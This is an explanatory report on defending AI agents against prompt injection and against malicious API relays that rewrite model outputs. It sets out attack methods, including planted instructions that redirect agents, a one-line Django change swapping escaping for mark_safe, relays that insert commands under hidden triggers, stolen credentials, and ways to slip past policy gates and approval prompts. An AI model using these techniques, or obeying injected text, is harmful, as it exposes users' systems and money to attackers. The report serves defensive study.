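The oldest rule of this kind is least privilege, which gives each program only the access it needs. David C recommends a version for language models from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A company would not let a stranger use its payment system, so a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to use it either.

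OpenAI compares an AI agent to a customer support employee who can give refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits the size of a refund. The clerk's company could likewise restrict its assistant to accounts the company has already verified and require a second employee to approve any new one. These rules work even if the fraudster deceives the model.

ChatGPT has a similar control on outgoing information. When the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, for example in a web address, the software either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation or blocks the transfer.

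OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows why agents should ask users to confirm consequential actions. In a test of OpenAI's Atlas browser, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent found a planted email in the inbox and followed its instructions to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI says it designs its agents to ask before certain consequential actions, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. It advises users to read these requests carefully, give specific instructions, and keep the agent logged out of websites when the task does not require an account.

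Whether confirmation catches an attack depends on what the person can check. Somebody who did not intend to resign will notice a resignation letter, but a clerk who sees a plausible account number beside the right supplier's name has no reason to reject it unless she compares it with another record.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these ideas into a test that developers can apply to a design. It lists three properties:

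- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If a task needs all three and the agent cannot start again with an empty context, a person should approve its actions, or the developer should provide another reliable check.

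Meta illustrates the rule with an email assistant. A spam message tells the assistant to collect the user's private emails and send them to the attacker. This attack requires all three properties. The developer can remove A by letting the assistant read only messages from trusted senders, B by running it without private data, or C by requiring approval for each message to a new recipient. Each change blocks the attack but makes the assistant less useful. Removing A also relies on the trusted senders keeping control of their accounts.

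The clerk's assistant reads suppliers' emails and has access to the accounts. If it cannot pay anyone or send messages, it satisfies the rule. But the fraudster can still get it to give the clerk a false account number, and the clerk can then make the payment herself. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent misinformation in an agent's answer, and that people may approve warnings without reading them.

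### Which defences work against false data

Training and screening are aimed mainly at instructions, and the Amazon filter described earlier missed many false statements.

Checking the agent's actions does not solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues tested eight defences, not including CaMeL, on an older model, GPT-4o-mini, with tasks in which the next step depended on something the agent had read. When planted text tried to make the agent use a different tool, the best defences reduced the attack's success rate to nearly zero. They did not help significantly when the text changed a value, a condition or the result of a calculation. In those cases, the agent took a permitted action for a false reason.

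CaMeL's fixed plan has the same limitation. Foerster and colleagues demonstrated an attack with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step to close any cookie notice, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's website. The attacker supplied false information to that step without adding any steps to the plan.

| Defence | Against a false instruction | Against false data |
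|---|---|---|
| Training to rank instructions | Lowers the success rate | Little help, unless a higher-ranked instruction says which sources to trust |
| Input classifier | Catches some attacks, with many false alarms | Misses many false statements |
| CaMeL's fixed plan | Prevents actions outside the plan | Does not stop false values or a wrong choice between planned steps |
| CaMeL's labels and policies | Can also block risky actions within the plan | Can reject a value from the wrong source, but not a false value from a trusted one |
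| Limited permissions | Limit the damage | Limit what the agent does, but not what a person does after reading a false answer |
| Confirmation by a person | Works if the person notices the unwanted action | Works if the person checks an independent record |

A CaMeL policy could enforce the rule suggested earlier, that the clerk's company accept bank details only from its own supplier records. None of these input checks would detect a change that a relay later made to the answer.

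### Whether prompt injection can be solved

Developers report progress. In December 2025, OpenAI described training an automated attacker to find weaknesses in its Atlas agent. The attacker tries an injection in a simulator, reads how the agent reasoned and acted, and revises its attempt. OpenAI then trains the agent against the attacks that worked. It had just released an updated model after this process uncovered a new class of attacks, and said the method could "materially reduce real-world risk". The attack success rates reported for 2026 models, some of them well below 1%, are consistent with that claim.

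In the same article, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It compared the problem to scams, which people keep inventing as others learn to recognise the old ones. Progress, for OpenAI, therefore means that attacks become rarer, more expensive and less harmful.

David C reached a similar conclusion by comparing prompt injection with SQL injection. He advises buyers to be wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce the risk.

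The practical disagreement is about how useful a defence is if it lowers the success rate of attacks but doesn't stop them all. Willison (2025) rejects the argument that, because no security measure is perfect, a defence that works 99% of the time is good enough. He replies that a correctly applied parameterised query stops SQL injection every time, and that correcting a programmer's mistake restores full protection. He thinks that if defences against SQL injection worked only 99% of the time, no online service using an SQL database would be safe.

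One reply is OpenAI's comparison with customer support, where companies already let fallible employees handle money and manage the risk with limits and checks. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist deception better than a person would. But many companies use copies of the same model, so an attack that works on one copy may work on thousands of others, which is less likely with a lie that deceives one employee.

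CaMeL shows that part of the problem has the kind of solution Willison wants. If the interpreter works correctly, no outside text can add an action to the plan, however many times the attacker tries. This does not contradict David C, who makes an argument about the model itself and recommends this kind of design. The guarantee comes from the software around the model, and it does not cover false data or tasks that require the system to follow instructions in a document.

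David C advises that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A company could still let its assistant find invoices and draft payments, while conventional software takes the account number directly from a verified supplier record.

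## Answers and tool calls changed after the model has produced them

Someone who controls a relay can give the clerk a false account number without misleading the model. The relay forwards her question unchanged, the model answers with the right account number from a genuine record, and the relay replaces that number before passing the response to her.

Safety training cannot prevent this tampering, because it only affects what the model generates. If a model refuses to write a dangerous command, the relay can replace the refusal with that command.

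### Prose for people and fields for agents

Luo and colleagues' division of a response into prose, x, and an executable part, c, shows where such a change does its damage. If the clerk's assistant could fill in payment forms, a relay could change one value in the tool call:

```
produced:   fill_payment_form(invoice: 4471, account: 20318846)
delivered:  fill_payment_form(invoice: 4471, account: 77150293)
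```

Before an agent runs a tool call, it typically checks the call's format: the named tool must exist, and the required arguments must be present and of the right type. The original call and the altered one both pass this check. A stricter check that the account exists would not catch the change either, because the fraudster's account is real.

An agent carries out the tool call it receives, so if the relay replaces the model's call with another, the agent carries out the replacement. It could detect the change by comparing the two calls, but it never receives the original. Xie and colleagues likewise argue that an agent cannot tell from the outside whether a relay has returned the provider's exact response or a substitute.

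The possible damage depends on the agent's tools. A coding agent can run commands and install software on a developer's machine, so a forged tool call runs with the developer's permissions. One altered command is enough to run an attacker's program there. Xie and colleagues tested their four classes of attack on an unprotected relay they had set up, and all four worked.

Some agents run code they find in the free text of a response, so for them part of the prose x belongs with the executable fields c. Altered prose can also affect later steps, because an agent usually sends the conversation so far with each new request. The model might then notice something odd in what appears to be its own earlier message, but the request passes through the same relay, which could alter it too.

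### One changed line in Django

In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the attacker runs a relay, and a developer has entered its address and their own access key in a coding agent's settings. The model, the provider and the agent all work as intended. The relay changes one executable field in the model's response and adjusts the rest to match.

Their most detailed example concerns Django, a widely used Python framework for building websites. Websites often display text that strangers have typed, such as comments. If a comment contains code and the site inserts it into the page unchanged, the code may run in the browser of anyone who reads it. This is called stored cross-site scripting. Websites prevent it by escaping the text, which means rewriting special characters so that the browser displays them instead of treating them as code.

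1. The developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a small bug in the way Django joins pieces of text.
2. The model produces a correct fix, in which a function called `escape_filter` still returns `conditional_escape(value)`. This escapes the text.
3. The relay changes that to `mark_safe(value)`, which tells Django that the text is already safe and needs no escaping.
4. Claude Code applies the edit, runs the tests and reports a verified fix.

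All the unit tests passed, and the outcome was the same with each of five models. The tests evidently did not check whether the function still made hostile text harmless.

Luo and colleagues call this "false-green verification", after the green mark that testing software shows when every test passes. They go too far when they also list the diff, which records the lines an edit changed, among the signals that would not alert a developer. The diff contains the new line, and a programmer who knows Django might well ask why a function meant to escape text now calls `mark_safe`. No developers took part in the experiment, so it does not show how many would miss the change.

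### Results with five models

The researchers repeated the attack with three commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two whose weights anyone can download (MiniMax-M2.5 and GLM-5.1). They started with 18 Django bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems. Twelve of these allowed a reliable edit that weakened security, making 60 instances across the five models. The usual public tests checked whether the bug was fixed, and a hidden test checked whether the code was still secure.

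The experiments also included 100 programming exercises per model from the APPS collection, and Agent Security Bench, a test in which an attacker tries to redirect agents working in ten professional roles. For comparison, they included ordinary prompt injection and a relay that rewrote the request instead of the response.

| Measure | Honest run | Prompt injection | Request rewritten | Response rewritten |
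|---|---|---|---|---|
| Django: hidden security test defeated | 10.5% | 21.6% | 55.6% | 69.0% |
| Django: public tests passed | 58.1% | 47.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| APPS: security weakened, among solutions that passed the public tests | 0% | 16.6% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Agent Security Bench: agent redirected | – | 42.6% direct, 28.1% indirect | 98.9% | 89.1% |

Models sometimes write insecure code without any attacker, as the 10.5% in honest runs shows. The attack on Django's security failed mostly where the model could not do the underlying task. The relay defeated the hidden test in 80–100% of runs for the types of weakness where the model could complete the work. It never did so for two other types, each represented by a single bug that the model failed to fix in every run.

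Newer models have replaced some of these five, but a better model might even help the attacker, because a developer is more likely to accept the altered code if the rest of the work is good.

### How much the figures show

The 99.7% figure covers only solutions that passed the public tests. Over all APPS tasks, including those where the agent failed or submitted nothing, the rate was 72.6%. The relay inserted the weakness itself, so the experiment measured whether the weakness was still there at the end and whether the public tests caught it, which they almost never did. Unlike in a prompt injection test, the attack did not have to overcome any resistance from the model.

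The Django result doesn't show exactly how often the attack produced a false green mark, which requires one patch to pass the public tests and fail the hidden one. The 69.0% and the 51.7% are separate rates, and on their own they only show that the same patch did both in somewhere between 21% and 52% of instances. Excluding six of the original 18 bugs may also have raised the success rate. If the attack had failed on all six, the rate over all 18 would have been about 46%.

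All the headline rates come from single runs. Luo and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 57.6–77.4% for the Django result, but the standard formula they name gives a slightly wider interval for 60 instances, about 56–79%. Even the wider interval is probably too narrow, because the 60 instances come from only 12 bugs, and the attack tended to succeed or fail on a bug for reasons that several models shared.

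Some figures in the paper also disagree with each other:

- The text gives the honest pass rate on Django as 61.0%, while the table gives 58.1%.
- The text gives the success rate of prompt injection on APPS as 12.4%, while the table gives 16.6%.
- No whole number of instances out of 60 makes 69.0%, since 41 would be 68.3% and 42 would be 70.0%. Forty out of 58 does, and the paper elsewhere mentions 58 altered Django responses, so two instances may have dropped out.

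These errors are small compared with the difference between 69.0% and 10.5%, so they don't undermine the main finding, but they are a reason not to rely on the decimal places.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with prompt injection is not like for like. An injected instruction works only if a trained model follows it, while a malicious relay can write an action directly into the response. The comparison shows that safeguards inside the model do not protect against changes made to its response afterwards, but it is weak evidence about which attack is more dangerous in practice. An attacker can send an email to anyone, but can rewrite a response only after gaining control of something on its path.

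Luo and colleagues also call changing the response a stronger threat than rewriting the request. That was true for code, but on Agent Security Bench, rewriting the request worked 98.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for changing the response.

The same benchmark illustrates why a refusal offers no protection. With MiniMax-M2.5, rewriting the response redirected the agent on 99.4% of tasks, though the study recorded refusals on 53.8%. If both figures cover the same tasks, the agent did what the attacker wanted on more than half of them despite a refusal.

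The researchers ran the relay themselves, using new-api, a popular open-source relay program, on an isolated system with their own access keys and no outside traffic. The experiments therefore show what a relay can do, but evidence that commercial relays tamper with responses has to come from tests of those services.

### Why input defences and content detectors missed the change

Defences against prompt injection did poorly, as expected, since they were designed for a different part of the path. On AgentDojo, with Claude Opus 4.6, the rewriting relay succeeded 74.6% of the time. Putting tags around outside text reduced this to 52.9%, and repeating the user's request after that text reduced it to 52.0%. A third method, KAD, reduced it to 45.6%, but the agent then completed only 48.3% of users' tasks, compared with 87.2% with no attack or defence. CaMeL, which fixes an agent's plan in advance,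 held the rate to about 14.5%, but it rose to 50.1% when the researchers adapted the relay to CaMeL.

Measures that act on the model's input had some effect even when the attack changed its output. An agent's task takes several turns, so these measures may have altered what the model did after the first forged tool call. They also made the agent worse at its work, which may have stopped some attacks along with some legitimate tasks.

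Detectors that read the altered code did no better. Luo and colleagues tested them on 353 altered APPS solutions and 58 altered Django patches, with each detector set to raise a false alarm on 5% of unaltered code. A filter that looks for statistically unusual text caught 30% of the APPS changes and 9% of the Django ones. A prompt injection classifier caught 2% and 9%, and a set of policy rules caught none. Flagging code at random would catch 5%, so only the filter's result on APPS was much better than chance.

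The changes were hard to catch because the new code was valid and plausible. Many legitimate programs call `mark_safe`, so its presence does not show that someone changed the response. The detectors examined what the code did, which does not indicate whether the model or the attacker wrote it.

The relay's tampering can sometimes be detected. Adjusting the rest of the response took an extra call to the model, which roughly doubled token use on altered turns. A customer who compared the bill with the visible conversation might notice. A statistical test that compares a batch of responses with the model's normal output flagged 54.2% of the altered runs. Neither method identifies the altered line, and both would probably detect the tampering only after the agent has acted. Luo and colleagues propose that the provider sign the executable fields so that the agent can check where they came from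 before running them.

### Whether people notice a changed command

Many agents ask the user to approve a command before running it. If a relay has replaced the command, the approval request shows the replacement, so the user has a chance to catch it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that closely matches this case. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

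The testers may have been less careful because they worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code of their own to lose. But the planted command was obviously dangerous, and a real attacker would choose something less conspicuous. Anthropic published the result to justify replacing most approval requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that people perform badly. Its figures from ordinary use are consistent with this result, though. Users approve 97% of requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them.

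The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. It looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, so a one-line edit to a project file, like the one in the Django example, might well pass. If the check ran on a model behind the same relay, the relay could change its verdict too.

### When only the prose changes

If a relay changes a sentence but not the executable fields, no software acts on the change, so the attack works only if a person believes the sentence. Luo and colleagues did not test this case. The closest evidence comes from two studies in which researchers manipulated the model's data, tools or instructions, and the model itself then produced the misleading text.

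In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked 303 people to do realistic tasks with agents based on GPT-4o. Each person did three of nine tasks, and every task contained an attack. In one, a hidden instruction in a tool's description made a travel assistant add $10 to a competitor's price. In another, hidden text in a questionnaire made a medical assistant report a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed. The researchers asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual or questionable.

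Overall, 14.1% of the study's participants noticed an attack. The rate was 8.6% for people who saw a single disclaimer at the start, 20.0% for those who saw a reminder beside every response, and 25.0% for those whose work was interrupted by an alert. The study's headline figure is the 8.6% from the disclaimer group alone. The paper also gives two different sizes for that group, 101 people in its description of the method and 183 in its results.

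The 8.6% also appears to be a share of tasks, not people. No whole number of people out of 183 gives 8.6%, but a group that size would complete 549 tasks, and 47 of 549 is 8.6%. Of the 303 participants, 85 (28%) noticed something at least once.

The study's design also makes detection look better than it was. Li and colleagues counted "unsure" as noticing. They also describe no comparison group whose agents worked normally, so some people who reported a problem may have been reacting to an ordinary flaw in the agent's work. By a stricter measure, 2.7% of the disclaimer group could describe what had gone wrong.

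It makes no difference to the reader whether an answer became false inside the model or on the way back from it, so in that respect the study applies well to a relay. It applies less well in tasks where the harm lay outside the text, such as the one in which a mail assistant leaked personal data and deleted the evidence. The travel task, which put a false figure into a fluent answer, is a closer match. People noticed something in 7.9% of cases with the disclaimer and 15% with the alert. A sentence altered in transit could be easier to spot if it contradicted the rest of the answer, or harder if only a digit had changed.

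The study also tested the alerts under more favourable conditions than most products could offer. They appeared when the agent's output was suspicious, which a real product would first have to detect. Some participants who saw warnings but missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the warnings as a sign of a well-run system.

A second study, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), measured what people did as well as what they noticed. In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers chose a book using a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When the chatbot listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. When it was instructed to promote them and hide the promotion, 40.7% chose one. Only 14.6% of people in this last group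 reported any bias.

This study also helps with the comparison that Li and colleagues lacked, because its figures imply that about 10% of people reported bias even when the chatbot's descriptions were neutral. A reporting rate of 14.6% is therefore only slightly higher than the rate without persuasive wording, although the wording changed many people's choices.

Choosing a book is a matter of taste, so the chatbot could influence the choice by emphasis, without saying anything false. The clerk, however, needs one correct number. A changed digit would not come with a sales pitch or odd phrasing to make her suspicious, so she would probably be less likely to notice than the people in either study. Luo and colleagues deliberately leave the prose unsigned, so their signatures would not help her either. She could discover the change only by comparing the number with a copy that had not passed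 through the relay.

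## What tests of commercial relays have found

Two other research teams tested relays that outside customers can sign up for, whereas Luo and colleagues ran their own. One of the two found nine relays that put malicious code into responses, and the other found none. The two teams covered different parts of the market and sent different requests, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

### Nine relays that inserted malicious code

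Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 428 relays in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from online shops hosted by Shopify. They collected the other 400, which were free, from public communities. One paid relay and eight free ones inserted malicious code into tool calls.

*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a blog post based on the full paper, describes how researchers tested the relays. They opened an account with each relay and connected a coding agent to it inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps harmful commands from doing damage outside it. The agent worked on tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and editing files. The sandbox ran every tool call the relay returned and monitored for unexpected network connections, file changes and new processes. A second agent reviewed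 the suspicious runs. The researchers counted a relay as malicious only if it had changed a tool call to use an attacker-controlled command or software package, so harmless reformatting did not count.

Two of the free relays hid their malicious behavior. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other changed commands only when the agent was running them without asking the user, and only in projects written in the programming languages Rust or Go. A customer who tried either relay with ten simple questions would have noticed nothing. Other relays may have had triggers that the researchers' tasks never set off, so the sample could have contained more than nine malicious relays.

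The researchers also sent secrets through the relays as bait. Some were login credentials for Amazon's cloud service that nobody had an honest reason to use, and somebody used the ones sent through 17 of the free relays. Another was the key to a wallet containing less than $50 of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, and one free relay emptied it. These figures leave out any relay that copied a secret but never used it.

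An honest relay can also expose its customers if it forwards their requests through other relays. Liu and colleagues set up badly secured relays as decoys. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, other people found the decoys and added them to working routes. The traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking for approval. A developer chooses only the first relay on the route and cannot see the rest, so the people running these sessions could not have known that their work passed through a decoy.

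### No confirmed injection among 20 relays

In October 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They asked for code and setup instructions, then used software to look for lookalike package names, hidden commands, unexpected web addresses and encoded text. They read every suspicious response in context. Over two rounds, they found no confirmed injections in 3,332 responses.

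As with the browser tests of Opus 5, a count of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. If 0.09% of responses contained injections, a sample of 3,332 would include none about one time in twenty. Wu and colleagues report 0.09% as a 95% upper limit and warn that it depends on the responses being independent, which they probably are not. Responses from one relay share an operator, and an honest operator will return clean responses whether the test collects one or 200.

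The number of relays is therefore a better guide to how common malicious operators are. In the first round, 19 of the 20 relays had usable results in this test. The same calculation with 19 in place of 3,332 gives an upper limit of about 15% of relays, even if the 19 were a random sample and the test never missed an injection.

### Why the two results differ

Chance alone could explain the difference. Liu and colleagues found injection in nine of 428 relays (2.1%), so a random selection of 19 from their sample would include none of those nine about two times in three. The second study also differed in ways that made an injection less likely to appear.

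| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Relays tested | 28 paid, 400 free | 20 with published prices |
| Main sources | Chinese-language marketplaces and communities | Recommendations from AI models, community lists, English web searches |
| Services left out | Enterprise and invitation-only relays | Enterprise relays, non-English sites, those that accept only cryptocurrency or need a large deposit |
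| Requests | Tasks for a coding agent with working tools | Separate requests with no agent |
| Planted secrets | Cloud credentials and a wallet key | None |
| Relays that injected code | 9 | 0 confirmed |

The requests each study sent matter most. The nine malicious relays rewrote tool calls, but Wu and colleagues mostly received code as ordinary text, so a relay that changes only tool calls would have had little to change. The second study might have caught a relay that started tampering after 50 requests, because it scheduled 185 requests for each combination of relay and model, but it would not have caught one that tampered only when an agent was working unsupervised on a Rust project.

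Neither study gives a rate for the whole market. Most of the free relays in the first study ran on one of two open-source programs. Only one of its 28 paid relays was malicious, which is too few to compare paid relays with free ones. Wu and colleagues did not choose their relays at random, and they sent all their requests from the United States. Both studies count a relay with ten customers the same as one with a million, so their figures do not show what share of requests is at risk.

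### Three defences on the caller's side

Liu and colleagues tested three defences that a developer can install without help from the relay or the model provider. The detection rates in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* come from commands that the researchers generated, not from the commercial relays.

A policy gate blocks any command that downloads from a website or installs a package not on an approved list. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for unusual features and flags the suspicious ones. The third defence, a log of requests and responses that nobody can change without detection, doesn't block attacks but helps people investigate them afterwards.

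| Attack or error | Policy gate | Anomaly screening |
|---|---|---|
| Altered command | Blocked 100% | Flagged 89.0% |
| Legitimate package replaced with a malicious one | Blocked 100% | Flagged 50.0% |
| Change made only under chosen conditions | Not measured | Flagged 50.9% |
| Harmless command (false alarm) | 1.0% | 6.7% |

The gate's perfect score holds only against an attacker who does not know about it. In a second test, the attacker either put the malicious code on an approved website or planted a script for a harmless-looking command to run later, and the gate missed every attack. The gate also needs both lists, because checking only websites would miss a replaced package, which the command still downloads from the usual trusted source.

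Anomaly screening has a worse trade-off. When the researchers tuned it to flag only 1% of harmless commands, it caught 43.5% of altered commands and almost none of the replaced packages. The original setting flagged 6.7% of harmless commands, which would interrupt the user many times a day because an agent can issue hundreds of commands in that time.

Neither defence can compare the command the caller receives with the model's original. To make that comparison, the caller would need evidence from the provider, or from a relay whose software it can verify, as in the design Xie and colleagues propose.

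### Forbidden tool calls and unexplained tokens

Wu and colleagues did find that some relays returned tool calls the requests had not allowed. Many of the requests declared a tool but told the model not to use it. Four relays returned a total of 30 calls to that tool anyway, 24 of them from one relay. A fifth relay returned two web search calls although the request had offered no tools. Neither the official services nor any relay in the second round returned such calls.

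The forbidden calls were for a dummy tool, and the researchers did not run them. The relay could have inserted the calls, dropped the restriction before forwarding the request, or made a mistake when translating between message formats. Whatever the cause, an agent can protect itself by rejecting any call that its own request prohibited.

The extra input tokens at five relays are harder to explain. For one short question, the official service reported 36 input tokens, while three relays reported 4,416 to 4,418. At each of the three, 4,224 of these tokens were cached, meaning that the service had already processed the same text and could reuse the work at a lower price. A long, hidden system prompt would produce a fixed block of this size, but a different way of counting tokens could give the same figure. Because the cached figure is identical, the three relays may share a supplier or an added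 prompt, though nobody outside can confirm this. The largest surplus, about 59,500 tokens, was at a relay that seems to present its requests as coming from a coding program.

Six relays let customers check their account balance automatically, and all six charged the correct amount, to the cent, for the token counts they reported. Only one of the six, labelled R11, was also among the five with large surpluses. At R11's listed prices, input for the short question would cost about 17 times as much as 36 ordinary tokens, though still less than a tenth of a cent. A customer who checked R11's bill against its price list would find no error, because the relay supplies both the bill and the token count.

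### Testing for model substitution with hard questions

A relay that sends requests for Astra to a cheaper model can still put Astra's name in the response, so a customer has to test how the model behaves to detect the substitution.

Wu and colleagues compared the accuracy of answers from the relay and the official service. They first put 96 questions three times each to Astra, Opus 5 and three cheaper models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-4.5-Flash). For each expensive model, they kept 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of the cheaper models usually got wrong. They then asked each question five times through the relay and five times through the official service, collecting up to 125 answers from each.

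If the relay answers h_r of n_r questions correctly and the official service answers h_o of n_o, the difference in accuracy is

RD = h_o/n_o − h_r/n_r.

At one relay, Opus 5 got 88 of 125 answers right, compared with 124 of 125 at the official service, a difference of 28.8 percentage points. The researchers used Fisher's exact test to calculate how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if both services were equally accurate. They flagged a relay if this probability, after a correction for the number of comparisons, was below 5%, or if it was below 15% and the difference was at least 20 percentage points.

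The test treats all 125 answers as independent, but a model that misses a question once is likely to miss it again, so some differences look more certain than they are. The researchers rechecked three of the first flags by treating each question as a single unit, and all three differences remained above zero.

### How much substitution the questions would miss

A relay can save money by using a cheaper model for only some of its answers. To find out whether the test would detect this, Wu and colleagues simulated relays that drew each answer at random from either the official model or a cheaper one. They ran 1,000 simulations for each combination and recorded how often the test flagged the mixture.

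| Official model | Cheaper model | 10% replaced | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Haiku 4.5 | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | GLM-4.5-Flash | 94.6% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | Luna | 2.1% | 54.2% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Astra | Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Astra | GLM-4.5-Flash | 53.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Astra | Luna | 0.0% | 4.0% | 77.7% | 100% |

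A relay that sent a quarter of its Astra requests to Luna would almost always pass. The official reference for Astra had 121 correct answers out of 125, and against that score Fisher's test flags a relay only if it gets 112 or fewer right. The genuine Astra answers in the mixture came from a later collection, in which the model got 124 right.

Suppose, as an illustration, that Luna alone would get 98 right. Replacing a share s of the answers lowers the expected score from 124 to

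124 − s × (124 − 98).

With a quarter replaced, the expected score is 117.5, well above the limit of 112, so the test flags only unusually bad runs. With half replaced, the expected score is 111, just below the limit, so the test flags most mixtures but not all.

Luna is hard to distinguish from Astra partly because its training data is more recent, so questions about recent events do not expose it. These simulations probably also overstate how well the test works, because the researchers chose the questions using the same cheap-model answers that they later put into the mixtures. A relay that used a different cheap model might go undetected more often. When the simulated relay replaced nothing, the test raised no false alarms in 1,000 runs for either model, but all those runs reused the same two sets of official answers.

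### Price and changes between rounds

In the first round, the test flagged seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price and two of the ten that charged the same or more. This was the study's main price comparison. If the nine flags had fallen on the 20 relays at random, a split at least this uneven would occur 7% of the time (p = 0.07), which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

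The researchers also tried a stricter count that included only relays flagged under four versions of the analysis. It found seven cheap relays and one full-price relay (p = 0.02). But they added this count after the main comparison had missed the threshold, and they say it should not be treated as stronger evidence. They had also enlarged the sample after seeing the results of a pilot with four cheap relays. The study gives some reason to suspect cheap relays, but three of the ten it tested had no flag, and paying full price did not guarantee a faithful service.

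The second round took place 11 to 18 days later and covered 35 of the 36 combinations of relay and model. Nine were flagged in both rounds, 19 in neither, five only in the first and two only in the second. For three of the five flagged only in the first round, the flag was based on a difference of less than nine points, so small random changes could explain why it disappeared.

Larger changes between rounds are more informative. At one relay, Astra's accuracy deficit fell from 24.0 points to 3.2. At another, which charged the official price, Astra scored slightly above the reference in the first round and 24.8 points below it in the second round, when it sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and sometimes answered the same question correctly. This would happen if the relay had started sending part of its traffic to an older model. Because a relay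 picks a provider account for each request, it may send identical questions through different accounts.

Wu and colleagues did not retest the official service against itself, so they cannot tell how many flags would change even if every relay stayed the same.

### Comparing distributions, ranks and tokens

A cheaper model may answer as accurately as the one the customer paid for but phrase its answers differently. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) therefore compares whole sets of responses. The tester sends the same prompts many times to both the relay and a trusted source, then tests whether the two sets of responses could have come from the same probability distribution.

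A common statistic for such comparisons is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = mean k(x, x′) + mean k(y, y′) − 2 × mean k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are trusted responses, y and y′ are responses from the relay, and k measures how similar two texts are. Suppose k is 1 for identical answers and 0 for different ones. If the trusted model answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%, two of its answers match 68% of the time. If the relay answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, two of its answers match 50% of the time, and a relay answer matches a trusted answer 50% of the time. Then MMD² = 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If both sources had the same distribution, MMD² would be zero, apart from sampling error.

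To judge whether 0.18 could be sampling error, the tester mixes all the responses, divides them at random into two new sets, and recalculates the statistic. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of random divisions that give at least 0.18. The test can detect a difference in wording that leaves accuracy unchanged, but it can also detect differences caused by a different system prompt or setting.

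*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) compares a relay's answers with those from a copy of the genuine model on the tester's own computer. In outline, the local copy generates answers to a prompt and scores them together with the relay's answer. If the relay uses the same model, its answer is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. If the relay's answers keep landing near one end, its output differs from the genuine model's. The method works only for models whose weights are public, so a customer could not use it to check Astra or Opus 5. The paper also does not test the method against a relay that knows about it and sends suspicious-looking prompts to the genuine model.

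*DiFR* (2025) checks individual tokens. The provider and the tester first agree on the model's weights, numerical precision, sampling settings and seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during generation. The tester then runs the same prompt and response through a trusted copy of the model. If the provider followed the agreement, the two computations should differ only by small rounding errors from different hardware. A wrong model, compressed weights or a different setting should produce larger differences.

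This is a much more direct check than a set of general knowledge questions, but it requires access to the weights and the provider's cooperation over the seed, which an ordinary relay customer does not have. A provider could use it to check a company it has licensed to run its model.

### Shadow APIs in research papers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", relays that sell access to proprietary models in regions the official provider does not serve, use their own credentials, and do not disclose where they send requests. They found 17 of these services in the code of 187 academic papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. If a service substituted a different model for the one requested, a paper's conclusions may describe a model that its authors never tested. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable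 identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the 17 had closed before the researchers wrote up their results.

The researchers tested eight models on each of three services between September and December 2025. They used LLMmap, a fingerprinting method that sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.8%), the closest match was not the model the service claimed to provide. In three more cases, the claimed model was the closest match, but the answers were unusually different from its normal ones.

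In four of the 11 mismatches, the fingerprint pointed to a larger or newer model than the customer had requested. For example, a request for GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5. A relay would usually lose money on such a substitution, so the fingerprint may have been wrong.

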